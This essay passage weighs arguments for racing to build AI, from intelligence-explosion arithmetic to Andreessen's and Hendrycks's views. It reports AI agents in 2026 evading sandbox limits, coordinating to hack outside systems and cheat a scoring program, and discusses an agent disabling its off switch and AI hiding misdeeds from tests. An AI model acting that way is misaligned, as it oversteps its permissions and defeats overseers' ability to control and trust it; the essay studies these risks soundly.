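The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion would require growth that is both extremely fast and sustained over several orders of magnitude, and that its proponents have not given good enough reasons to expect such growth. To show the danger of extrapolating a curve, he cites a 1960 forecast that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if growth continued.

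Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Thorstad cites an estimate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so keeping chips improving at the same pace took far more labour and money. He says using AI researchers does not remove this difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves. Chips also run into physical limits. And the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole becomes only ten times faster.

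His local-versus-global objection, which he aims at the philosopher David Chalmers, also applies to Yudkowsky. Evolution met no increasing difficulty on the way to the human brain, but improvements beyond that point might be harder. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that it would be odd for the difficulty to begin exactly where humans happen to be. He is probably right, but it could begin a little further on, and the prize premise requires that it not begin until well past the human level.

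Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it, since exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings. This is his weakest point because, as Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the usual chess rating is a logarithm. The same progress is exponential if you measure the odds of beating a fixed opponent instead. Intelligence has no agreed natural scale, so whether AI is speeding up can depend on the units.

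Ord partly supports the sceptics on the main question. Economists often model self-improvement with the equation d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*, where *A* is the AI's capability. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is even slightly greater than 1, capability becomes infinite at a definite date. Nobody expects capability to become literally infinite, but the model suggests that it would accelerate very rapidly before something stopped it.

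Ord points out that the equation treats feedback as instantaneous. In reality, an AI must design a successor, and somebody must train it, before the successor can do any research. He calls the time this takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, so capability cannot become infinite in that period, however much each generation adds. It can do so only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, while the gains add up without limit.

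An old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how this could work. Suppose AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which adds up to four. If no doubling can take less than a month, the process settles into doubling once a month after almost four years, and growth from then on is only exponential.

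Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. A better training method may take months to try, and a new technology for making chips may take decades. He describes a plausible course in which AI progress accelerates from human speed to machine speed, continues exponentially for a while and then levels off. But he warns that this could still be dangerous. If self-improvement did nothing more than make research ten times faster, we would get a decade of progress every year.

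So a project does not need an infinite explosion to pull away from its rivals. Thorstad disputes that growth would keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude, but he accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to a much smaller advance. His arguments about bottlenecks also apply to smaller advances, because bottlenecks limit how large the speed-up could be.

### What a six-month lead is worth

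Ord observes that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and one a few months behind. Some invented numbers show by how much. Suppose one project is six months ahead of another and both improve at the same rate:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage | Advantage if the rival copies everything after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Month | 64-fold | 8-fold |

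With yearly doubling, a six-month lead puts the leader half a doubling ahead, a ratio of 2^½, or about 1.4. With monthly doubling, the same six-month lead is six doublings, a ratio of 2⁶ = 64. If everything leaks after three months, the leader is only three monthly doublings ahead, a ratio of 2³ = 8.

This shows that faster growth makes a given lead more valuable, as Yudkowsky argued, and that leaks take away much of that value, as Hanson argued. It also shows a weakness in Hanson's position, which depends on leaks speeding up along with everything else. If capability doubled every week, a rival that copied everything after three months would be 13 doublings behind, or more than 8,000-fold. Perhaps the rival's own AI would help it copy faster. But a company could also keep its best model for its own research, leaving less to copy. Carl Shulman, another guest in the debate, thought the leader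 would do this, while Hanson thought the money to be made from selling would be too tempting.

Whether an eightfold or 64-fold advantage is decisive depends on what the capability is for and, as Ord's point about chess ratings suggests, on the scale used to measure it.

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people who want to race have not decided which of these worlds they live in. If AI is a normal technology, even one as important as electricity or the car, the race has no winner. Thomas Edison got rich, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. If there is an intelligence explosion, a country six months behind China could find overnight that China has starships. But nobody would have had a chance to test each version of the AI before it became the next, so it would almost certainly not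 be doing what its makers wanted. Whether the AI was aligned would then matter far more than who built it.

Alexander allows one exception. If some group knew how to align such a system and others did not, he would want that group to build it first. He also says he would not much mind which of today's leaders controlled a world of unlimited wealth, as long as they were not sadists. He reasons that rulers who cannot be overthrown have no need for prison camps. I would not put much weight on that, since rulers have also been cruel for reasons other than fear of revolt.

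The dilemma is a strong objection to anyone who dismisses alignment as science fiction but relies on the same science fiction to describe the prize. It is less conclusive in intermediate cases. With monthly doubling, a six-month lead might be very valuable, and developers would have weeks rather than minutes to examine each new system. An advocate of racing could then consistently care about both speed and alignment. But the growth that makes the lead valuable also shortens the time for checking, so the two concerns conflict most when the case for racing is strongest.

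### AI research by AI in 2026

For most of this debate, AI doing AI research was hypothetical, but it has now begun. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work. The next month, Infobae reported that, according to an Anthropic securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code the company added in September, and each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

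The code figures sound more dramatic than they are, because writing code is only part of research and more code is not the same as more progress. The 26 percent figure is more relevant but less reliable, since Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. By Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks, if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest went at its old pace, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent it would be ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. This calculation is crude, because AI also helps with the work that people lead, but it suggests that the speed-up could stay modest for a long time and then grow very quickly as the last human tasks disappear, if they do.

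The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier in response to the evidence. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029. The new forecasts relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

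This weakens the claim that self-improvement is too speculative to plan for, but we still can't tell how far the process will go. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on what happens later. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times. We can conclude even less about locality, or whether one project would pull far ahead of the rest, because Anthropic's figures describe one company and its rivals have coding agents too. If all of them speed up together, Yudkowsky will have been right about the pace, but no single project will win everything, as Hanson argued.

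### Humans against machines

The comparison with chimpanzees still seems apt for one contest, the one between people and AI. Hanson attributed our lead over chimpanzees to the barrier between species, and a similar barrier separates people from software. AI systems may be able to pass improvements to one another, but people cannot install those improvements in their own brains.

Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that an advanced AI could redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Yudkowsky had made the same point about Hanson's shared economy of AIs. Even if no single system took over, he wrote, humans would be like a country that no one can invest in and that cannot adopt any of the new technologies. An AI that thought thousands of times faster than us would gain little by spending a subjective year explaining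 an idea to someone who could barely follow it.

Hanson answered that people could live on what they owned. Most conflicts in our society happen within a system of peace and property, where the winners rarely do much harm to everyone else, and he saw no reason to assume that new kinds of minds would be different. Shulman doubted that this system would last. In Hanson's future, vast numbers of software workers would earn just enough to pay for their hardware, and their owners would switch them off when better ones came along. Shulman did not expect the workers to accept this quietly, and he argued that if their owners could make them accept it, someone could use the same control to take over the world. This objection to relying on property rights seems right to me, though it is about copies of human brains, which would share our fear of death.

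At a conference in Dubai in 2017, Elon Musk said that people might need to merge with digital intelligence to avoid becoming irrelevant, and he complained about how slowly typing gets information out of our heads. His company Neuralink makes implants that connect the brain to a computer. Such a connection could be very useful, particularly to people who are paralysed, but it would do little about the limits this argument began with. The neurons would still fire about a hundred times a second, and the joint system would have to wait for them whenever it needed a human decision. Yudkowsky compared the brain to a huge mass of undocumented code that nobody designed for upgrading. He thought a benevolent superintelligence might manage the upgrade, but that we would already have won by the time one existed.

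In 2023, Marc Andreessen used the same contrast between evolved and engineered minds to argue that the machines would have no interest in competing with us, in which case slowness would matter less.

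## Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay: machines without evolved drives

Andreessen helped create Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and lobbies on AI policy. In June 2023 he published "Why AI Will Save the World" on the firm's website. A week earlier, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement calling AI a possible cause of human extinction. Andreessen compared people with that fear to an apocalypse cult and suggested that professional AI safety researchers are paid to be gloomy. His income depends on AI too, so it seems best to focus on the arguments rather than motives.

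He goes through five common worries. He denies that AI will kill us, ruin society, cause mass unemployment or make inequality crippling. He agrees that it will help bad people do bad things, but he thinks existing laws and defensive uses of AI can deal with that. Then he names the risk he considers greatest, which is that China achieves global dominance in AI and the West does not. His argument for racing has four steps:

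1. AI did not evolve, so it has no inherited drive to survive or compete.
2. It therefore has no goals of its own that could turn it against us, and people will control it.
3. The dangers that remain come from people who use AI, and the greatest is that China wins.
4. The West should therefore build AI, and spread it through the economy, as fast as it can.

The first step is close to a plain fact, and the argument depends mostly on steps 2 and 3. Step 2 supports the risk premise, because if AI cannot turn on us, developing it quickly cannot cause that particular catastrophe. Step 3 supports the stakes premise by making a Chinese win look much worse than an American one.

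The fourth step also needs the prize premise, which two of Andreessen's own arguments contradict. He argues that AI will not make a few owners rich at everyone else's expense, because companies earn most by selling a new technology to the whole world, so everyone soon gets it. He also argues that a ban would be futile because AI is like air and will be everywhere. If everyone gets AI anyway, it is unclear what China would have won. Hanson could have used both points against the idea of a lasting lead.

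Andreessen's answer seems to be influence. He expects China to export AI for controlling populations through the 5G networks it runs, the countries it lends to and apps such as TikTok. That worry is reasonable, but it is about whose products other countries adopt, and having the best model six months before China would not obviously stop them from adopting Chinese ones.

### Elephants and the Terminator

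In September 2019, before Andreessen's essay, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that machines lack our drives. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. On this definition, intelligence does not supply the goal. Natural selection gave animals their goals by favouring those that survived and reproduced. Our ancestors were often violent primates who used intelligence to gain social dominance, so we tend to assume that anything intelligent will want to dominate.

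Zador and LeCun used elephants to distinguish intelligence from the drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Males fight for dominance because the strongest get to mate. An AI that has never competed for food or mates should have no instinct for survival, and they concluded that it could serve whatever goals we set. Steven Pinker had made a similar argument in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, where he traced the fear of a robot uprising to a confusion of intelligence with a will to power.

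Neither piece has much to do with racing. Zador and LeCun thought that armies would almost certainly use AI as a weapon, that it might put many people out of work and that it could fail in life-critical uses. Someone with those concerns could support arms control or retraining programmes as easily as a faster American build-up. Andreessen's claim about China is a separate premise, which a reader can reject while accepting the argument about evolution.

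The weak point is the phrase about goals "we set". Zador and LeCun cited Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots from harming humans, as an example of a sensible goal. But many of Asimov's stories are about how laws like this go wrong.

### Dangerous goals without instincts

A lack of evolved drives would rule out dangerous goals only if evolution were their only source. The best-known argument that they can arise in other ways is called instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set it out in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), which argues that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources unless its designers took great care. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the argument, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains its most widely read statement.

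The argument that machines could seek survival and power without evolved drives starts from a system that has a goal and chooses the plan most likely to achieve it. The system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, if nobody changes the goal, and if it has more money, computers and information. So systems with completely different goals will tend to choose some of the same means, even if they don't value survival or power for their own sake.

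Suppose an office program has to finish a report by noon, and only success or failure counts. It has an 80 percent chance of finishing if nobody interrupts it, but there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. If it can disable the switch, its chance rises to 80 percent. If it can also raise its chance to 90 percent by taking over a colleague's computer, the best plan is to do both. The program has no fear of death and no grudge against the colleague, and the calculation could be the same if its job were to sort holiday photographs.

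After the 2019 essay appeared, the computer scientist Stuart Russell put a similar case to LeCun in an online debate, using the example of a robot that fetches coffee. LeCun replied that once the robot had delivered the coffee, it would have no further reason to protect itself. He also thought that only very foolish designers would leave safeguards out of a powerful machine's objective, and that designers could add new ones whenever the machine misbehaved. In the office example, a big enough penalty for touching the switch would keep the program from touching it.

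This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a machine with a goal must try to take over the world. A small task gives a machine only limited reasons to grab power, and a program that never thinks of disabling the switch will not do it. But LeCun concedes the main point, because his reply makes our safety depend on the safeguards, whereas step 2 made it depend on the machine's lack of an evolutionary past. Designers have to foresee the harmful shortcuts or survive the first time a machine takes one. They also need a way to build the penalty into the machine.

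Bostrom agrees with Zador and LeCun that intelligence does not come with any particular goal, but he disagrees with them about how much harm a harmless-looking goal can do.

### Training and control

LeCun's safeguards would be easiest to add if engineers wrote an AI's objective line by line. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object that nobody builds modern AI that way, and they describe it as grown rather than crafted. Engineers write a training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the enormous collection of numbers that makes up the model so that its outputs score better. The resulting model may write excellent code, but nobody chose what each number does, and nobody can find the model's goal by looking through them.

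They think the resulting goals may differ from the ones the trainers intended. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, which gave us a taste for sweetness. We now satisfy that taste with artificial sweeteners, which provide almost no energy. A trained system might likewise pursue a goal that only happened to coincide with good behaviour in training.

Pope's objections to evolutionary comparisons concerned how fast AI might improve, but they also apply here. Unlike evolution, developers can test what goals a model has, change the training and try again. This is a reason to doubt Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty about disaster. But they have identified an ambiguity in the word "engineered". It can mean that a mind did not evolve, or that its makers chose how it works and can control it. Andreessen's argument depends on the second meaning, but step 1 establishes only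 the first.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, criticised Andreessen's essay soon after it came out. He pointed out that people often fail to control what they build. The scientists behind the Chernobyl nuclear plant, for example, did not want it to melt down. He also thought that Andreessen was talking about something potentially more powerful than any human. Andreessen compared AI to a toaster, but a few pages later he said it would probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". A fault in such a system, unlike one in a toaster, could be a disaster even if the machine wanted nothing.

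Robert Wright, a journalist who has written several books about evolution, complained in *Marc Andreessen's Mindless Techno-optimism* (2024) that Andreessen made sweeping claims with hardly any elaboration. His main example was jobs. Andreessen had dismissed earlier fears about outsourcing, arguing that by 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. But people who worried about outsourcing thought that jobs would move from America to countries such as China, and a worldwide total does not show whether they did. Wright's point is a good reason to check Andreessen's other confident claims, but it does not refute the claim about AI's motives. Wright left Andreessen's more specific arguments about AI for a later issue.

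Wright has since questioned the contrast between evolved and engineered minds. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he recalled giving GPT-4 an elaborate story about a student and a professor and asking what the student would feel at the end. GPT-4 answered with one word, "schadenfreude". He concluded that by learning to predict human writing, neural networks reconstruct some of the mental functions that natural selection built into us. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*, he said that training is at least as much like natural selection as like learning.

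The comparison with natural selection is only partly right. A model in training does not compete for food or leave offspring, and training rewards good scores whether or not they relate to survival. (Dan Hendrycks's claim that competition between AI systems will select for selfish traits is a separate argument.) Wright's point about human writing seems stronger. A model trained on billions of pages by people who fear death and seek status may learn to imitate those traits without having evolved them, so even step 1 guarantees less than it seems to.

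### The incidents of 2026

Andreessen called the fear of AI takeover unscientific and asked what testable hypothesis lay behind it. In 2023 there was little evidence beyond thought experiments and laboratory demonstrations. Since then, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) have broken into real companies' systems during security tests, and investigators have studied why.

The largest case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that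 OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this, which casts doubt on the claim that people control AI because they own it.

OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examine about a week of the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat.

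Models of this kind write out their reasoning as they work. The investigators had an AI sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
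| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of the agents, then, were trying to pass a test. The attack was unnecessary, because they had already worked out how to produce the correct answers. They kept going because they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, it did not, and the agents could have had full marks by submitting what they had.

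Agents often acknowledged that they did not have permission to carry out the attack, and one declined to take part for that reason. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this manipulation. Such concerns rarely made much difference, though, and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

The agents also showed very little sign of a survival instinct. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs or ruin their scores, because the results would help the others. One reasoned that its prospects were already close to zero, so the sacrifice was rational. This behaviour may have come from training, since a researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to cooperate with other agents in some settings.

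These findings are less certain than they look from the numbers. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more material than they could read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol and could not rule out that it had misled them, since a version of it had taken part in the attack. They did not have time to check the table of motives in detail. They also did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

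In September 2026 Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. In July the company had described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that its targets were simulated. In September it concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. Researchers replayed parts of the worst incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, and the model, Claude Mythos 5, gave up its attack only when the evidence was unambiguous.

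But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what they had done. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent of the time. Newer models may therefore be safer in this respect, although the two tested acted harmfully only after saying, correctly, that the environment was a simulation.

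The assessment is also relevant to whether an "engineered" system is under control. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no definitive cause, but it found that more alignment training reduced the problem. That is roughly what you would expect if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how developers make these systems, and Pope is right that developers can correct them.

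### Takeover in miniature, or a test gone wrong?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave the more alarming interpretation in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She had expected to find a few agents stealing answers. Instead, she thought the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier to an AI takeover. She imagined later agents hiding inside an AI company, recruiting newer models and gradually gaining control of its research. She thought agents would probably be able to set up such an operation within six months, though she acknowledged that the July agents had not been trying very hard to hide from people.

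Others saw a less sinister failure. The computer security expert Alan Woodward told Scientific American that this was not really an AI running amok, and the magazine described a system that had pursued its objective much too far. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blamed the unpredictability of language models and saw no sign of a rogue intelligence, but he was writing in July, a month before METR's findings came out. Unpredictability could explain why one agent wanders off course, but it doesn't explain well why hundreds of agents divided up the work and kept at it for days.

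The two interpretations agree that the agents were trying to do well in a test, and neither requires an AI that hates people or wants to rule them. Zador and LeCun were right to expect machines without our instincts. But 66 of the 100 agents wanted infrastructure or credentials, which were not part of their assignment and were useful only as means to other goals. Omohundro's argument predicts this. It also fits the agents' lack of self-preservation, because an agent that thinks its own task is lost has no instrumental reason to keep running. It does not explain why agents helped one another when doing so did not advance their own tasks.

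It is hard to say how much this tells us about other situations. These were hacking exercises, so the models were already looking for ways into computer systems, and their safeguards were weaker than those in the public versions. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have inferred so confidently what Claude believed from what Claude wrote, and METR's table of motives depends on the same kind of inference. Breaking into a company to pass a test is also far less extreme than killing everyone.

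Still, step 2, the claim that AI has no goals and is controlled by its owners, is false of the agents of 2026. A more cautious claim, that AI will never do anything catastrophic, could still be true, but it needs a separate defence because "it's not alive" doesn't support it.

### The case for racing without step 2

Even if AI can acquire dangerous goals without evolved drives, much of Andreessen's essay still holds. AI might still bring new medicines and large productivity gains, and each year of delay might mean more deaths. But this is a reason to want AI soon, not to race, because patients benefit whichever country invents the drug. His fear of an authoritarian government using AI to control people also holds, since it doesn't depend on the machines being harmless.

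He can no longer leave loss of control out of the calculation. Racing might still be right for someone who thinks that Chinese dominance would be terrible and permanent, and that the extra risk from hurrying is tiny. But that person has to compare the two dangers, and Andreessen doesn't help them do so because he thinks one of the dangers is imaginary.

Patel argued that much of the harm from China developing AI first would come from its probable neglect of alignment. If so, an American company that neglects alignment in order to win could cause much the same harm. China may not be negligent, since a ruling party that tolerates no rivals has strong reasons to want obedient machines. Andreessen most fears an obedient AI controlled by the Chinese government, and that possibility does give the West a reason to care who is first. But as Scott Alexander argued, who builds AI matters much less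 if nobody can control it.

Andreessen could argue that the risk is small because AI will not change things quickly. In April 2026, a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* summarised his view that a world of eight billion people is too messy to change as soon as utopians and doomers expect. If he is right, there will be more time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour. But slow change would also make a short lead less valuable, which weakens the case for hurrying to get one.

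## Dan Hendrycks's 2023 paper: competition as natural selection among AI systems

Three months before Andreessen's essay, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI does evolve. Zador and LeCun had said that machines lack our drives because they never competed for food or mates. Hendrycks replied that AI systems compete to be used. Companies and armies copy the systems that help them beat their rivals, and they drop the others. If this is natural selection, AI systems may end up with the selfish traits of evolved minds, and a race will speed this up.

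Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an organism's or a system's own information, often in ways that harm others. The behaviour doesn't have to be intentional. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear, since lions that carried it would leave fewer cubs of their own. By this definition, an AI that takes over someone's job may be selfish even if it has no concept of a person.

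Instrumental convergence is about what a single system with a goal would find useful. Hendrycks is asking which systems will become common.

### Variation, inheritance and fitness

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: the members of a population must vary, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. These conditions apply to languages and computer programs as well as to animals.

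AI systems vary because different users, such as banks and armies, want different things from them. Hendrycks expects many advanced systems to exist at once, unlike Yudkowsky, who thought a single one might leap ahead of the rest. New systems resemble old ones because engineers adapt existing models, and even when they start from scratch they reuse data and training methods. Some systems also attract more users and imitators than others. Hendrycks compares them to web browsers. Internet Explorer died out despite Microsoft's monopoly, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

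AI clearly meets the conditions for natural selection, but Hendrycks points out that car designs and musical genres do too. He worries more about AI because AI systems can act on their own, may eventually manage without people, and compete with us directly.

The geneticist George Price expressed selection as an equation. If systems pass on a trait unchanged, its average level changes in each generation by

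Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where *z* is the amount of the trait a system has, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and *w̄* is the average number of copies. The covariance is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. So the equation predicts that deceit will spread if deceitful systems get copied more, but it can't tell us whether they do.

### Two firms and a relaxed rule

Hendrycks expects some companies to weaken the instruction "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law", which gives an AI more options. Hypothetical numbers show when this change would be profitable.

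Suppose two advertising firms each earn $100 million a year using AI agents to run their campaigns. The first firm's agent never breaks the law. The second firm switches to a ruthless agent, which earns an extra $5 million a year by misusing private data. If the authorities find out, fines and lost customers will cost the firm $100 million. The ruthless agent is more profitable on average if the chance of getting caught is below 5 percent a year. At 2 percent, the expected loss is $2 million and the firm averages $103 million a year.

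The first firm must now copy its rival or fall behind. Its managers may not even realise that they are choosing a criminal, because all they see is an agent with better results. Suppose that other firms copy successful agents too, so that in each generation the ratio between the two types changes in proportion to their earnings. If each type starts with half the market, this happens:

| Chance of getting caught | Average earnings with the ruthless agent | Its market share after 25 generations | After 100 generations |
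|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $103 million | 68% | 95% |
| 5% | $100 million | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | $95 million | 22% | under 1% |

A 3 percent advantage is enough to take over nearly the whole market eventually, and Hendrycks thinks AI generations could become extremely short. If the chance of getting caught is 10 percent, selection favours the cautious agent instead. But law enforcement also gives an advantage to agents that hide their crimes. A new version of the ruthless agent that cut its chance of getting caught from 10 percent to 2 by hiding its crimes better would start to outcompete the cautious one.

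Fines also require a government with power over the competitors. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, describes two hypothetical countries run by AI. One devotes itself to its people's pleasures, while the other spends less on people and more on resources and technology, and may eventually take over the first. Nobody could fine the second country, so Hendrycks's argument seems stronger for a race between states than between companies.

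### Why deceit and power-seeking might spread

An AI can win users by being useful or by merely seeming useful. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be correct, so when those people are wrong, developers reward the model for agreeing with them. An AI built into a company's daily operations is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to stay in use. An AI with more money and influence can do more for its owner, which encourages others to adopt it.

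Developers can test for bad behaviour, but Hendrycks expects the tests to miss systems that misbehave only when they are unlikely to be caught. Volkswagen, for example, fitted cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests and let them pollute the rest of the time. Similarly, human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because many aggressive people restrain themselves when they might get caught. Even an AI that always reported its beliefs honestly could be dangerous if it had deceived itself. Anthropic's 2026 finding that Claude had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue its attacks looks like a mild case of self-deception, though nobody has shown that selection between generations caused it.

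The theory is also rather flexible. Hendrycks points out that selfishness in his sense doesn't require self-preservation, since a worker bee that dies defending the hive helps its relatives spread the information they share. That could fit the OpenAI agents that sacrificed their own runs in July 2026. But if both self-preservation and self-sacrifice count as selfish, we need to know in advance which to expect. Training is also a simpler explanation for what those agents did.

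Hendrycks cites historical evidence that AI has already lost some safety features. Engineers could read the rules that Deep Blue used to play chess, while the neural networks that replaced such programs are much more capable and much harder to inspect. This shows that competition can favour performance over transparency, but not that it favours deceit.

### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks proposes several defences and admits that each has weaknesses. Developers could train an AI to consult a simulated parliament of moral theories, so that it doesn't take any one theory to extremes. They could add an artificial conscience, a separate program that blocks immoral actions, and use other AI to inspect a system for hidden plans. Governments could regulate AI as they regulate aviation.

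Hendrycks's most unusual proposal is an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that work together to stop any one of them from seizing power. It would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and he concedes that it would be catastrophic if the group turned against people. That danger is a more serious worry now than it was in 2023, because hundreds of OpenAI agents have since worked together to attack Hugging Face.

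Most of these measures make particular systems safer, but a rival that skips them might still win. Hendrycks therefore calls for unprecedented cooperation between companies and between countries to remove the competitive pressure. He imagines military commanders who are certain to lose a war unless they give their AI more autonomy, and who estimate a 10 percent chance of losing control of it if they do. They might well accept that risk, and so might their enemies, in which case AI could win the war instead of either side.

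This argument counts against the risk premise in the case for racing, because if Hendrycks is right, rivalry adds to the danger even when every developer means well. An advocate of racing could answer that a decisive winner would end both the competition and the selection it causes. In Hendrycks's own optimistic scenario, one well-meaning company dominates AI, but he considers this highly improbable.

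### Dogs, wolves and AI

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, inherit traits, and differ in how many offspring they have. Yet most breeds are friendly, because breeders kill or neuter dogs that attack people.

In the wild, nobody chooses which animals reproduce, and those that look after themselves tend to leave more offspring. Boudry and Friederich call this blind selection. Domesticated animals acquire whatever traits people want because people control their breeding. Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks switches between meanings of "natural selection". He uses a broad definition, which includes breeding, to show that AI undergoes natural selection, and then predicts selfishness, which only blind selection tends to produce.

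By their test, current AI is domesticated. People decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild and copying itself. Developers also borrow ideas from one another and make large, planned changes, whereas natural selection mostly works on small, random ones. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adds that even when AI systems design their successors, people will at first decide which ones get computing power.

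Hendrycks had anticipated this reply. He says that a company under pressure has little choice, and that picking the most competitive AI is itself part of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that a product's competitiveness depends on customers and the law. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular version of their paper, Boudry (2025) extends the argument to governments, saying that even a hostile one that wants killer robots will want them to obey it.

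This is a strong reply to the claim that competition must produce ruthless machines. But the comparison with airlines relies partly on plane crashes being hard to hide, whereas an AI's deceit may go unnoticed for years. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that nobody fully understands how current AI works, and point out that breeders knew nothing about genes either. That is true, but breeders could see whether a dog was aggressive. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters". A developer who sees only a test score will select whatever raises it, including undetected cheating.

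Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI would have a reason to hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain how it became selfish. For selection to make AIs selfish, they say, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, and developers would have to keep failing to correct it. They see no compelling reason to expect this. Their argument works well against stories about an AI with a secret long-term plan, but less well against cheating in training. A model can find a high-scoring trick by chance, without intending to deceive, and if its trainers miss the trick, they will reward it.

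The two sides sometimes describe the same behaviour differently. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that AI will not want to dominate us. It argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and inclined to flatter its users, and calls this the opposite of selfishness. Hendrycks also predicts flattery, but he counts it among the traits that help an AI spread at our expense. Both accounts predict an AI that is good at pleasing people, which does not necessarily benefit them.

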